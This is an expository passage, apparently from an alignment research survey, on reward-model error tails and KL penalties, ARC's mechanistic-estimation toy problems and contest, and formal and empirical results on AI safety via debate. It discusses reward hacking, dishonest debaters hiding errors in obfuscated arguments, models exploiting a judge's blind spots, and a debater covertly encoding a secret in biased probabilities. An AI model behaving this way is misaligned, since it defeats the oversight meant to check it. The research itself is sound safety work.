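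In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested this on two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 random strings looked roughly normally distributed. So did the larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, but its rewards for random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-reward strings found only modest rewards, on very improbable text. Using the best string 1% of the time would add about 19 bits of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

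These results suggest light-tailed errors, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. Light tails also don't fully explain how RLHF behaves, because earlier experiments found that optimising too hard for a reward model makes outputs worse, which independent, light-tailed errors would not cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works.

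### Other ways to limit the damage

A different measure of closeness can exclude the bad policies. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests limiting how much more likely a policy can make any action than the starting model does. The policy in the 1/x³ example makes its extreme outputs about seven trillion times as likely, so a modest limit would rule it out.

Another option is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x), which penalises large increases in rare outputs much more heavily than KL divergence does. For the same policy, it is about 44 million. *Correlated Proxies* reports experiments in five environments, where it often prevented reward hacking better than KL divergence did. Changing the policy can raise the average error by at most the square root of the product of the χ² divergence and the error's variance under the starting model. But this guarantee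 also depends on the tail. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x^1.5, its variance is infinite, and policies with arbitrarily small χ² divergence can again have arbitrarily high rewards.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a guarantee for a third family of measures, the Rényi divergences of order above 1. Any fixed limit on such a divergence limits how far the reward can rise, provided the reward's tail is sub-Weibull, meaning it shrinks at least about as fast as e^(−xᵃ) for some a above zero. Sub-Weibull tails include some heavy tails for which limiting KL divergence does not limit the reward, such as e^(−√x), but not power laws such as 1/x³.

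Developers can also change the reward. A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar outputs. In its experiments, a KL penalty greatly improved policies trained on the original reward model but worsened those trained on the pessimistic one.

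## Toy instances: what a small case can and cannot test

A toy instance is a simplified case of a general claim, small enough to settle by proof or experiment. For example, a case with just a camera and a fire alarm was enough to refute a claim about resampling any latent variable. Toy instances can also expose a bad definition before anyone has spent years on it. And they require researchers to produce a method. If researchers believe that understanding a network's structure helps to estimate its average output, a specific problem requires them to find an algorithm that uses the structure to make the estimate.

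Success in a toy instance is harder to interpret than failure. It may show that the general claim has some content, or only that the case was too simple for the claim to fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked through a series of cases, starting with very simple ones.

### Counting triangles

ARC stated a no-coincidence principle for graphs before it turned to circuits. The setup has three groups of n points. Each pair of points from different groups is joined independently with probability p, which ARC made proportional to 1/√n. A triangle is three points, one from each group, that are all joined to each other.

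If n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, about 3 million of the 300 million possible edges are present. There are 10¹² possible triangles, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being complete, so the expected number of triangles is a million, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. ARC calls the number of triangles an outrageous coincidence if it is at least on the order of n^(1.75 + ε), for some fixed ε > 0. Here n^1.75 is 10 million, which is 4,500 standard deviations above the mean. ARC chose the exponent so that, if triangle counts were normally distributed and n were large enough, one would not expect any possible graph to reach the threshold by luck.

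The proposition is that, for every ε above zero, there is a linear-time verifier that reads the list of edges and an advice string, and meets two conditions:

- If n is large enough, every graph with that many triangles has an advice string that the verifier accepts, with a length at most proportional to the number of edges.
- For a random graph, the probability that any such string exists tends to zero as n grows.

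This is true. Suppose someone picks 215 points from each group and joins each one to all the chosen points in the other groups. This creates about 9.9 million triangles but adds fewer than 140,000 edges, under 5% of the total. The advice could list the chosen points, and the verifier could count the edges among them.

Linear algebra covers the less obvious cases. We can write the edges between two groups as a table of 0s and 1s and subtract p from every entry. In a random graph of this size, multiplying a vector by this table never lengthens it by a factor of much more than 20, which limits the excess to about 20 million triangles. A graph with far more triangles must either have an unusual number of edges, overall or at some points, or have a table that stretches some vector too much. The verifier can check the edge counts without advice. To check the table, it needs only a vector supplied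 by the advice and one multiplication, which uses each edge once. With the cluster of 215 points, the table stretches a suitable vector by a factor of more than 200.

The verifier has to run in linear time because a polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles without any advice, which would make the proposition trivial. For each of the million edges between the first two groups, it could check about 100 neighbours in the third group, which takes roughly 100 million steps in total.

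ARC concluded that this domain was not rich enough, since the principle was true for a relatively uninteresting reason. In the argument above, one kind of structure, an overstretched vector, explains every coincidence that the edge counts do not. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents, but ARC judged that those domains were not rich enough either. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute permanents exactly, so a quantity can be hard to compute and still be a poor test of whether coincidences have reasons. Circuits are a harder test because they can carry out any computation, so a verifier might have to recognise many more kinds of structure.

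### Intersecting half-spaces

The first problem ARC tackled under the matching sampling principle (MSP) was also geometric. Given some random directions in a space with many dimensions, what fraction of all directions lies within 90 degrees of every one of them? Each direction defines a half-space, so the answer is the fraction of the space where all the half-spaces overlap. If each half-space cut the remaining region exactly in half, 20 of them would leave about one part in a million, and measuring that by sampling would take millions of tries.

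Neyman and colleagues solved the problem by adding one half-space at a time. The exact region corresponds to a function that is 1 inside it and 0 outside. This function soon becomes too complicated to store, so after each step they replace it with the best-fitting low-degree polynomial.

Two half-spaces whose normals are 60 degrees apart share exactly 1/3 of all directions. A degree-zero polynomial is a constant, so it captures only that the first half-space contains half of all directions, and it gives an estimate of 1/4 for the overlap. A degree-one polynomial also captures that points in the first half-space lean towards its normal, which makes them more likely to lie in the second half-space. This raises the estimate to 0.330.

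Higher-degree polynomials give better estimates but take longer, so the algorithm uses the highest degree it can handle in the time sampling would take. The obvious way to find the best polynomial was too slow. Neyman and colleagues sped up the search by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, a standard family that suits Gaussian distributions.

ARC later used the same approach to estimate how many solutions a random logical formula has. The approach roughly matched sampling on that problem but did less well on random permanents. The half-space problem has no obvious importance for AI safety, but it led to a method that works on other problems.

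### Cumulant propagation

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network of weighted sums and activation functions, like those in Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture. Wu and colleagues studied MLPs with random Gaussian weights and random Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over all inputs. The average over all networks is zero by symmetry, so it would be useless as an estimate.

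The algorithm describes the activity in each layer by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian, and are zero if it is exactly Gaussian. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K:

1. It starts with the inputs, which have mean 0 and variance 1. All their other cumulants are zero.
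2. It works out the cumulants of every weighted sum in the next layer. The rules for this are exact. For example, the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means.
3. It estimates how the activation function changes the cumulants, using a polynomial approximation to the function and dropping the less important terms.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it reaches the output, and returns the means.

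A tiny network shows what each order contributes. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussian inputs. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁) and another computes ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2). A neuron in the next layer applies ReLU to the first result minus the second.

| Method | Average output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances only, with the hidden neurons treated as independent | 0.329 |
| Means, variances and the covariance | 0.197 |
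| Exact answer | 0.153 |

The second estimate is still wrong because the difference between the two hidden neurons is far from Gaussian, and only the higher cumulants reflect this. In a wide network, each weighted sum has hundreds of terms and is nearly Gaussian, so the higher cumulants matter less.

A naive version of the algorithm fails even on wide networks. The covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n in a network of width n, so its higher powers are negligible. But a neuron's variance does not shrink as n grows, so dropping terms that involve its powers causes a large error. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate method for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. With this and one other correction, the squared error in their experiments shrank roughly as 1/nᴷ, as their theory predicted. Without the corrections, the error stopped shrinking as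 width increased.

At a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 on networks with 2 hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Sampling that spreads the inputs evenly beat ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events, ARC's main reason for wanting such estimates. They estimated how often a neuron near the output would exceed a threshold. Sampling could draw about 5,700 inputs in the computing time they allowed, so it was worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,700. For events about 100 times rarer than that, the algorithm's typical error was under 30%. It outperformed the alternatives they tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

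### A contest on deeper networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on these results. Contestants write a program that reads the weights of a random MLP and estimates its average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling. ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid black-box sampling entirely.

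The warm-up round of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, in June 2026, used networks with 8 hidden layers and a width of 256. Phase 1 kept the width but increased the depth to 32 layers. The best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers and a width of 1,024 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

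*Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* is a write-up of one Phase 1 entry. In the discussion under it, a contestant measured how much the shape of the network matters. The table gives the squared error of a second-order method divided by that of plain sampling with the same amount of arithmetic, so a value below 1 means the second-order method is more accurate.

| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
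|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

At the Phase 1 shape, sampling and the second-order estimate perform about equally well, but this comparison uses only 512 inputs for sampling, and the Phase 1 budget allowed about 65,000. Sampling improves with more inputs, while a larger budget does not improve the second-order estimate. Tracking more cumulants did not help much at this depth. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. Some of the better entries combined the two approaches. One used a quick analysis of the weights to find neurons that are almost always on or off, and concentrated its sampling on the rest.

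Cumulant methods did better in Phase 2. In September, 504aldo, a contestant ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard, published a third-order method. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo estimates that such methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200 at the new shape. Part of the improvement came from a regularity that 504aldo noticed but could not explain: certain fourth-order quantities are roughly proportional to the covariances. The method applies this rule to every network, with constants fitted to eight examples, and doing so halved the error. It is hard to say whether the method is mechanistic, because it never samples the network it is given but assumes that this network resembles eight others, which ARC's working rule seems to forbid.

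The contest also showed that a limit on computation can need revision even in a simple setting. In Phase 1, programs could do arithmetic that the official counter missed, so the organisers counted it by elapsed time instead. In Phase 2, they banned such arithmetic.

The contest can support the MSP but cannot refute it, because that would require ruling out every mechanistic estimator. The success of cumulants in Phase 2 is little evidence about deep, narrow networks, since the organisers chose a network shape that suited cumulants. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or when width is fixed and the required error shrinks towards zero.

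### What random networks leave out

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Networks with random weights are part of the base case. Hilton expects the inductive step, updating the estimate as training changes the weights, to be much harder.

Unlike trained networks, random networks have no learned structure to explain, so the estimators for wide random MLPs need no advice. Results about these networks therefore cannot test whether every trained network has a good enough explanation, let alone whether an algorithm can find it during training.

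Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, without running either network on sample inputs. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because their guarantees apply only to random weights, and the weights stop being random as soon as training begins. They suggest treating trained weights as a mixture of a random part and a structured part that training selected, but leave the details to future work.

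ARC's most direct attempt to handle learned structure uses a network with one very wide hidden layer and trains only the second layer of weights. Cumulant propagation may fail here, because training can make the high-order cumulants large. Neyman and colleagues instead describe the network by the coefficients of a polynomial, which they supply as advice. In November 2025 they thought they could learn these coefficients alongside training, but they were still looking for an efficient way to compute an estimate from them.

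Even small trained networks are hard to understand. Hilton (2026) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding the next one, which has 432, and failed. A random MLP with 4 hidden layers of width 256 has over 300,000 weights. ARC can estimate its average output very well, so size is clearly not what makes the trained models hard.

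Winer admits that the Alignment Research Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of structure. It has also spent very little time on real inputs, which do not come from a known distribution. Winer's simplest example of this problem is a single input x drawn from a Gaussian with known variance but unknown mean. One can estimate the mean from samples of x, then use the model's structure to calculate the average output.

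Estimating the mean from the samples and calculating the model's expected output from it can be much more accurate than averaging the model's outputs on those samples. Suppose the variance is known to be 1, the true mean is 0, and the model outputs 1 when x is above 3 and 0 otherwise. With many samples, the squared error of the calculated estimate is about 69 times smaller than that of the sample average. But the calculation depends on knowing that the distribution is Gaussian, and nobody has a comparable formula for the questions people ask a chatbot.

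The general claim is far more ambitious than any of these cases. Wu and colleagues point out that it implies we could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play.

### When a toy success is evidence

Success in several toy cases can be misleading. When sampling uses N inputs, its squared error is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite. An OpenAI model disproved the stronger conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, making this sum finite. Hilton and colleagues nevertheless found such estimators for random logical formulas, for products of random tensors (tables of numbers with several dimensions), and for any composition of linear operators. The first two cases involve only random objects and the third involves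 only linear steps. Since computations in general need not be random or linear, these successes were weak evidence about all computations.

It matters more whether the reason for the success would also apply in the general case. The triangle proposition holds because edge counts and overstretched vectors account for every coincidence. There is no reason to expect the same of circuits, so the proposition is almost no evidence for the no-coincidence conjecture. Cumulant propagation works because wide layers are nearly Gaussian. Its success is good evidence about other wide random networks, especially since the theory correctly predicted how the error would shrink and which corrections were necessary. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, where learned structure can make layers far from Gaussian.

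A toy instance is also a better test if the claim could plausibly have failed there. Few people would have been surprised that dense clusters explain extra triangles. The half-space problem was a better test, because ARC did not know how to match sampling when it started, and the method it found also worked elsewhere. ARC would learn more from succeeding with one of the AlgZoo models than with another random network, because the estimator would have to use structure that training had produced.

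Neyman and colleagues suggest that random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, might be another rich enough case. Such networks can in principle run any program, and interesting structure is much more likely to arise in them by chance than in a random MLP. An estimator would have to handle that structure even though the network is untrained. They expect this to be much harder than the MLP problem, and think a solution might be major progress towards the full principle.

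## One intuition, several theorems: "honest debaters win"

People who cannot check an AI system's answer to a hard question may still be able to judge an argument about it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) therefore proposed training two AI systems to debate each other. Both systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

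The intuition is that the truthful side has an advantage even if the judge is much weaker than the debaters, because a liar's opponent can point out the lie. Irving and colleagues state their central claim as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Researchers have since proved several formal versions, which differ in the questions covered, the computing power of each debater, and the definition of winning.

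### Settling a long computation with one step

Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. The judge can add but has time to test only one number for primality. Alice must split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to examine next.

| Range | True count | Alice's claims | Bob's choice |
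|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 4 in 0–7 and 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 8–11 and 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 1 in 12–13 and 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 14 is not prime and 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules against her. Alice's two new claims must add up to her previous one, so if the previous claim was false, at least one of the new ones is too. If she had told the truth from the start, Bob could only have challenged true claims.

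Doubling the range adds only one round, so 100 rounds are enough to count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰. The same method works for any long computation. Alice states what the computer's memory contained halfway through, and Bob picks the half with the mistake. After 20 rounds, a dispute about a million steps narrows to a single step.

### Debaters with unlimited power

Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about PSPACE for a version of the game in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. It contains NP and coNP, along with questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

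They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge that lets the debater with the right answer win on every instance, against any opponent. The debate needs only polynomially many statements.

The proof treats a debate as a series of quantifiers. If only Alice speaks, the judge can settle questions of the form "does some text pass this check?", which are the questions in NP. If Bob may reply, the question becomes whether some statement by Alice passes the check whatever Bob says. Each further statement adds another "some" or "every", and polynomially many statements can express any question in PSPACE.

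*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that the judge needs to read almost nothing. Suppose the dispute is about the output of a circuit with a million gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes 20 bits, and then the values of that gate and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. More generally, the judge can settle any PSPACE problem by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input.

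Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. For example, Bob can expose a false count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ only if he knows which half of the range Alice miscounted. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that no AI system, however superhuman, is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. It argues that a theory of debate should start from what systems can learn.

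The theorem also uses a narrow meaning of "honest". It shows that the debater with the right answer can win, but does not require that debater's other statements to be true. In the formal game, statements are strings of bits, and only the judge's rule gives them meaning.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described what happened when people debated in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution. (It has nothing to do with the cryptographic obfuscators that hide how a circuit works.)

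In the standard example, N is a 600-digit product of two large primes that neither debater knows. Alice claims N is prime. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root of N, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that N is not prime, so Bob knows Alice's argument contains an error. But to find the false claim, he would have to learn roughly how large the smaller factor is, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If he guesses, he has about a 10% chance of being right in each round, and the debate lasts about 300 rounds.

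Letting Bob win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere would not help, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, entirely correct argument. The judge would need a way to tell the two situations apart.

This example shows that the theorem of Irving and colleagues does not extend to debaters with limited computing power, even when they are equally matched and the original question is easy for both. It does not contradict the theorem, since a debater with unlimited computing power could factor N.

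### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limited the honest debater to polynomial time while still allowing the dishonest one unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers T-step computations that may consult human judgement, which they model as an oracle (a black box that answers questions).

Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements is constant in T. The rules also allow cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without communicating.

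Alice can no longer hide an error, because Bob can carry out the same computation and compare every line. She also cannot use her argument about the factors of N, since writing it out would mean checking about 10³⁰⁰ possible factors. But the honest side must also write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very powerful AI system might reach a correct answer that has no such argument of polynomial length.

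People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let each human answer be random and require the computation to be K-Lipschitz. If no question's probability of a "yes" changes by more than δ, the probability that a K-Lipschitz computation outputs "yes" changes by at most Kδ. Without such a condition, tiny errors at every step could add up to a wrong answer. The judge then accepts a correct claim with probability at least 3/5 and an incorrect one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

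In their example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to three quarters.

The number of judgements is proportional to K² and does not depend on T. But in the published protocol, the judge settles a disputed human judgement by asking the same question roughly 20 million times, even when K = 1.

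Even when the verdict is correct, the winner can use the debate to convey something unrelated to the question, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out. With K = 1, the judge accepts any probability within 1/600 of the poll's result. Suppose a million steps of the computation are fair coin tosses. Alice could report a 50.1% chance of heads each time if some secret is true, and 49.9% if it is false. Bob would lose if he objected, and the bias would hardly affect the verdict, but anyone who counted the heads could work out the secret about 98% of the time. Holland and colleagues propose checking for biases that persist over many rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work.

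### When one debater is enough

Debate is not always necessary. A 1992 result shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any correct answer in PSPACE. The result requires an explicit description of the computation, so it fails when the computation can consult a black box such as human judgement. If the output depends on all the black box's answers, the judge would have to check every one.

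Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, proved that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction ε of the human answers never changes the output. The judge can then check a sample of the answers. If the prover is limited to polynomial time, the sample size only has to be proportional to 1/ε, under standard cryptographic assumptions. They argue that robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes. They consider it less realistic to assume, as debate does, that the two AI systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

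### Prover–estimator debate

In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters have to write out the entire argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, wanted a debate that again examines only one path through a long argument, but without letting Alice profit from flaws that nobody can find. Their solution is to ask Bob for probabilities instead of asking him to locate the flaw:

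1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks her claim into q subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. This subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. After d rounds, human judgement settles the last claim.

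Alice gains if Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are inconsistent with his earlier probability for the claim in the direction she predicted, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction. The stakes rise every round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger the more Bob agrees with her answer.

In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a probability of 90%. Alice does not know which one is false either, so she has no reason to call any of his probabilities too high or too low.

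Bob could also treat a true argument the same way. Suppose Alice correctly argues that N has no factors by showing that each of 20 ranges contains none. Bob could deny her conclusion by doubting every range slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable.

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors about its subclaims can cause only limited errors about its conclusion. More exactly, for every ε and every joint probability distribution over answers to the subclaims, if each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then the answers lead to the wrong conclusion with probability at most ρε. This includes distributions in which the errors occur together.

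The smallest possible ρ depends on how the conclusion follows from the subclaims:

| The conclusion follows if | Subclaims that are true | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 subclaims are true | 20 | 20 |
| More than half of 20 are true | 20 | 2 |
| More than half of 20 are true | 15 | 3 |
| More than half of 20 are true | 12 | 6 |

When the conclusion needs all 20 subclaims, Bob can claim a 20ε probability that exactly one is false, while giving each subclaim only an ε chance of being false. When the conclusion needs only a majority and all 20 subclaims are true, at least ten answers must be wrong together for the conclusion to come out false, which has probability at most 2ε.

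For example, suppose a debate has a single round of subclaims. Alice's claim is true and her argument is 2-stable, but Bob gives the claim a probability of only 60%. With the stakes that suit ρ = 2, this reduces his initial loss by 0.1. To stay consistent, he must understate some subclaim's probability by at least 20 percentage points. Alice chooses that subclaim, and he loses 0.2 when a human judges it. If he tells the truth about the subclaims instead, he loses 0.2 for inconsistency. But if the conclusion needed all 20 subclaims, he could understate each by just 2 points and lose only 0.02, so he would gain by lying.

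Alice could instead defend a true claim that N is prime by running a randomised primality test 20 times. A prime passes every run, while a composite number passes each run at most a quarter of the time. A majority vote among the runs is a 2-stable argument if neither debater controls the random choices.

### What the stability theorem proves

The theorem covers questions for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a person could check, given enough time. If Alice knows a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, she can guarantee herself an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to zero, even if her argument is unstable and nobody can find its flaw. Stability is therefore necessary only for honest arguments to succeed.

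The definition of stability above comes from a July 2026 revision. According to that revision, the main theorem in the first version failed because of that version's definition of stability. The first version limited Bob's error about each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones, and the problem seems to be that this ignores errors that occur together. Suppose 20 subclaims are true and the conclusion holds if a majority of them are. If Bob gives each subclaim an independent 10% chance of being false, he gives the conclusion only about a 7 in a million chance of failing. But he could instead give the first subclaim a 10% chance of being false and believe that, if it is, all the others are false too. He then gives the conclusion a 10% chance of failing, although his overall probability for each subclaim is only 10 percentage points off.

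The theorem also defines "comparable" computation generously. Bob may run Alice's strategy as part of his own, and the bound on his computation contains a factor of at least 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With 20 subclaims, that factor is about a trillion, but the theory ignores it because it treats q as a constant. The proof also constructs Bob using a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

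Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she objected that stability excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct, and that the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post. Irving largely agreed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

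They also show that majority votes can make an argument stable if there is enough independent evidence for each claim. But the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If Alice presented the same faulty evidence in 20 forms, the vote would give false reassurance. Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge, as two copies of one model might, and that it would fail if Alice were much stronger.

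### Which version implies which

| Version | Questions covered | Honest side's computing power | Opponent's computing power | Conclusion | Part of the intuition it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited debate (2018) | All of PSPACE | Unlimited | Unlimited | The right answer can always win | Every lie has a refutation |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Those with a complete argument, of polynomial length, that a person could check | Polynomial | Unlimited | The honest side wins always, or usually if human answers vary | Telling the truth is affordable |
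| Prover–estimator debate (2025) | Those with a stable argument that the prover knows | Close to the opponent's, if q is small | Limited | Honesty earns more on average | Hidden flaws do not pay |

The 2026 result about reading few bits strengthens unlimited debate, since it has the same kind of debaters and a judge who reads less. No other version in the table implies another. A winning strategy in unlimited debate may take exponential time, so a polynomial-time debater may be unable to carry it out. Doubly-efficient debate covers far fewer questions. Leaving human judgement aside, a polynomial-time judge could check all of its arguments without any debate. The theorem is interesting because its judge does much less work than that.

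Doubly-efficient debate and prover–estimator debate differ in the order of their quantifiers. In doubly-efficient debate, one honest strategy beats every opponent. In prover–estimator debate, Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's, so there may be no single strategy that works against every dishonest Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her current strategy. The guarantee for prover–estimator debate is weaker, but the debaters no longer have to write out the whole argument.

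Proving a theorem about debate would not be enough to make a system safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that debate would also need good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and some guarantee that training explores enough strategies.

### What experiments have tested

Most experiments test the informal claim that debate helps a weaker judge. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies from 2023 and 2024 with human and model judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

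*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate, consultancy and showing the judge only the answer as ways for a weaker judge to reward a stronger model, and found that debate helped. It also describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen. But success in all four games fell as that system became stronger.

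These results are encouraging for the intuition but have little bearing on any of the theorems. A judge's greater accuracy with debate does not show whether the honest side could always have won, or how much computation it would have needed.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a stronger model on mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a weaker model as the judge. Debate reduced reward hacking, but accuracy levelled off below what training on verified answers achieved. When one debater gave a flawed derivation, convincing the judge of the true solution was much harder for the other to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. The paper concludes that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The theorems exclude this problem by assuming a judge who checks a disputed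 step correctly, or at least in line with typical human opinion.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested a specific formal version, prover–estimator debate. They trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on debates about long reading passages, and a larger model settled the final claims. Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

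Guan and Hou do not regard this as a refutation of the theory, and it could not be one, because the theorem's conditions did not hold. The theorem requires the prover to know a stable argument, but this prover could not produce a coherent one. The estimator also learned to match the larger model's verdicts, whereas in the theorem it competes directly for the prover's reward. The experiment does raise the question of whether training would reach the honest equilibrium, which the theorem does not settle. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to how such models learn, not just to their size, but their evidence for this is weak because they tested only small models with shallow debates.

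They also did not test obfuscated arguments, which the protocol was designed to handle. Irving said in 2025 that most experiments since the original ones with human debaters were too underpowered to detect the problem. A suitable test would need long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate, and honest arguments of similar length for comparison. Barnes suggests using well-trained human judges and checking whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

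## Checking that the formal statement still says what was meant

The first version of the prover–estimator debate theorem had an exact definition of stability, but it was the wrong one, because it ignored errors that occur together. A draft can fill every slot in a formal statement and still miss what its writers intended. A draft conjecture should therefore pass four tests:

- No cheap trick satisfies it.
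- It is not equivalent to something that experts already believe is false.
- Its failure would count against the intuition behind it.
- It implies the practical claim that motivated it.

### Cheap tricks and hidden equivalences

Trivial algorithms satisfied several of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) drafts of the no-coincidence conjecture, for example by copying the answer from the advice. Similar algorithms are worth trying on any new draft. None is known to work on the final version, but ARC accepts that a cleverer verifier based on sampling might still trivialise it, and would then want to revise the statement.

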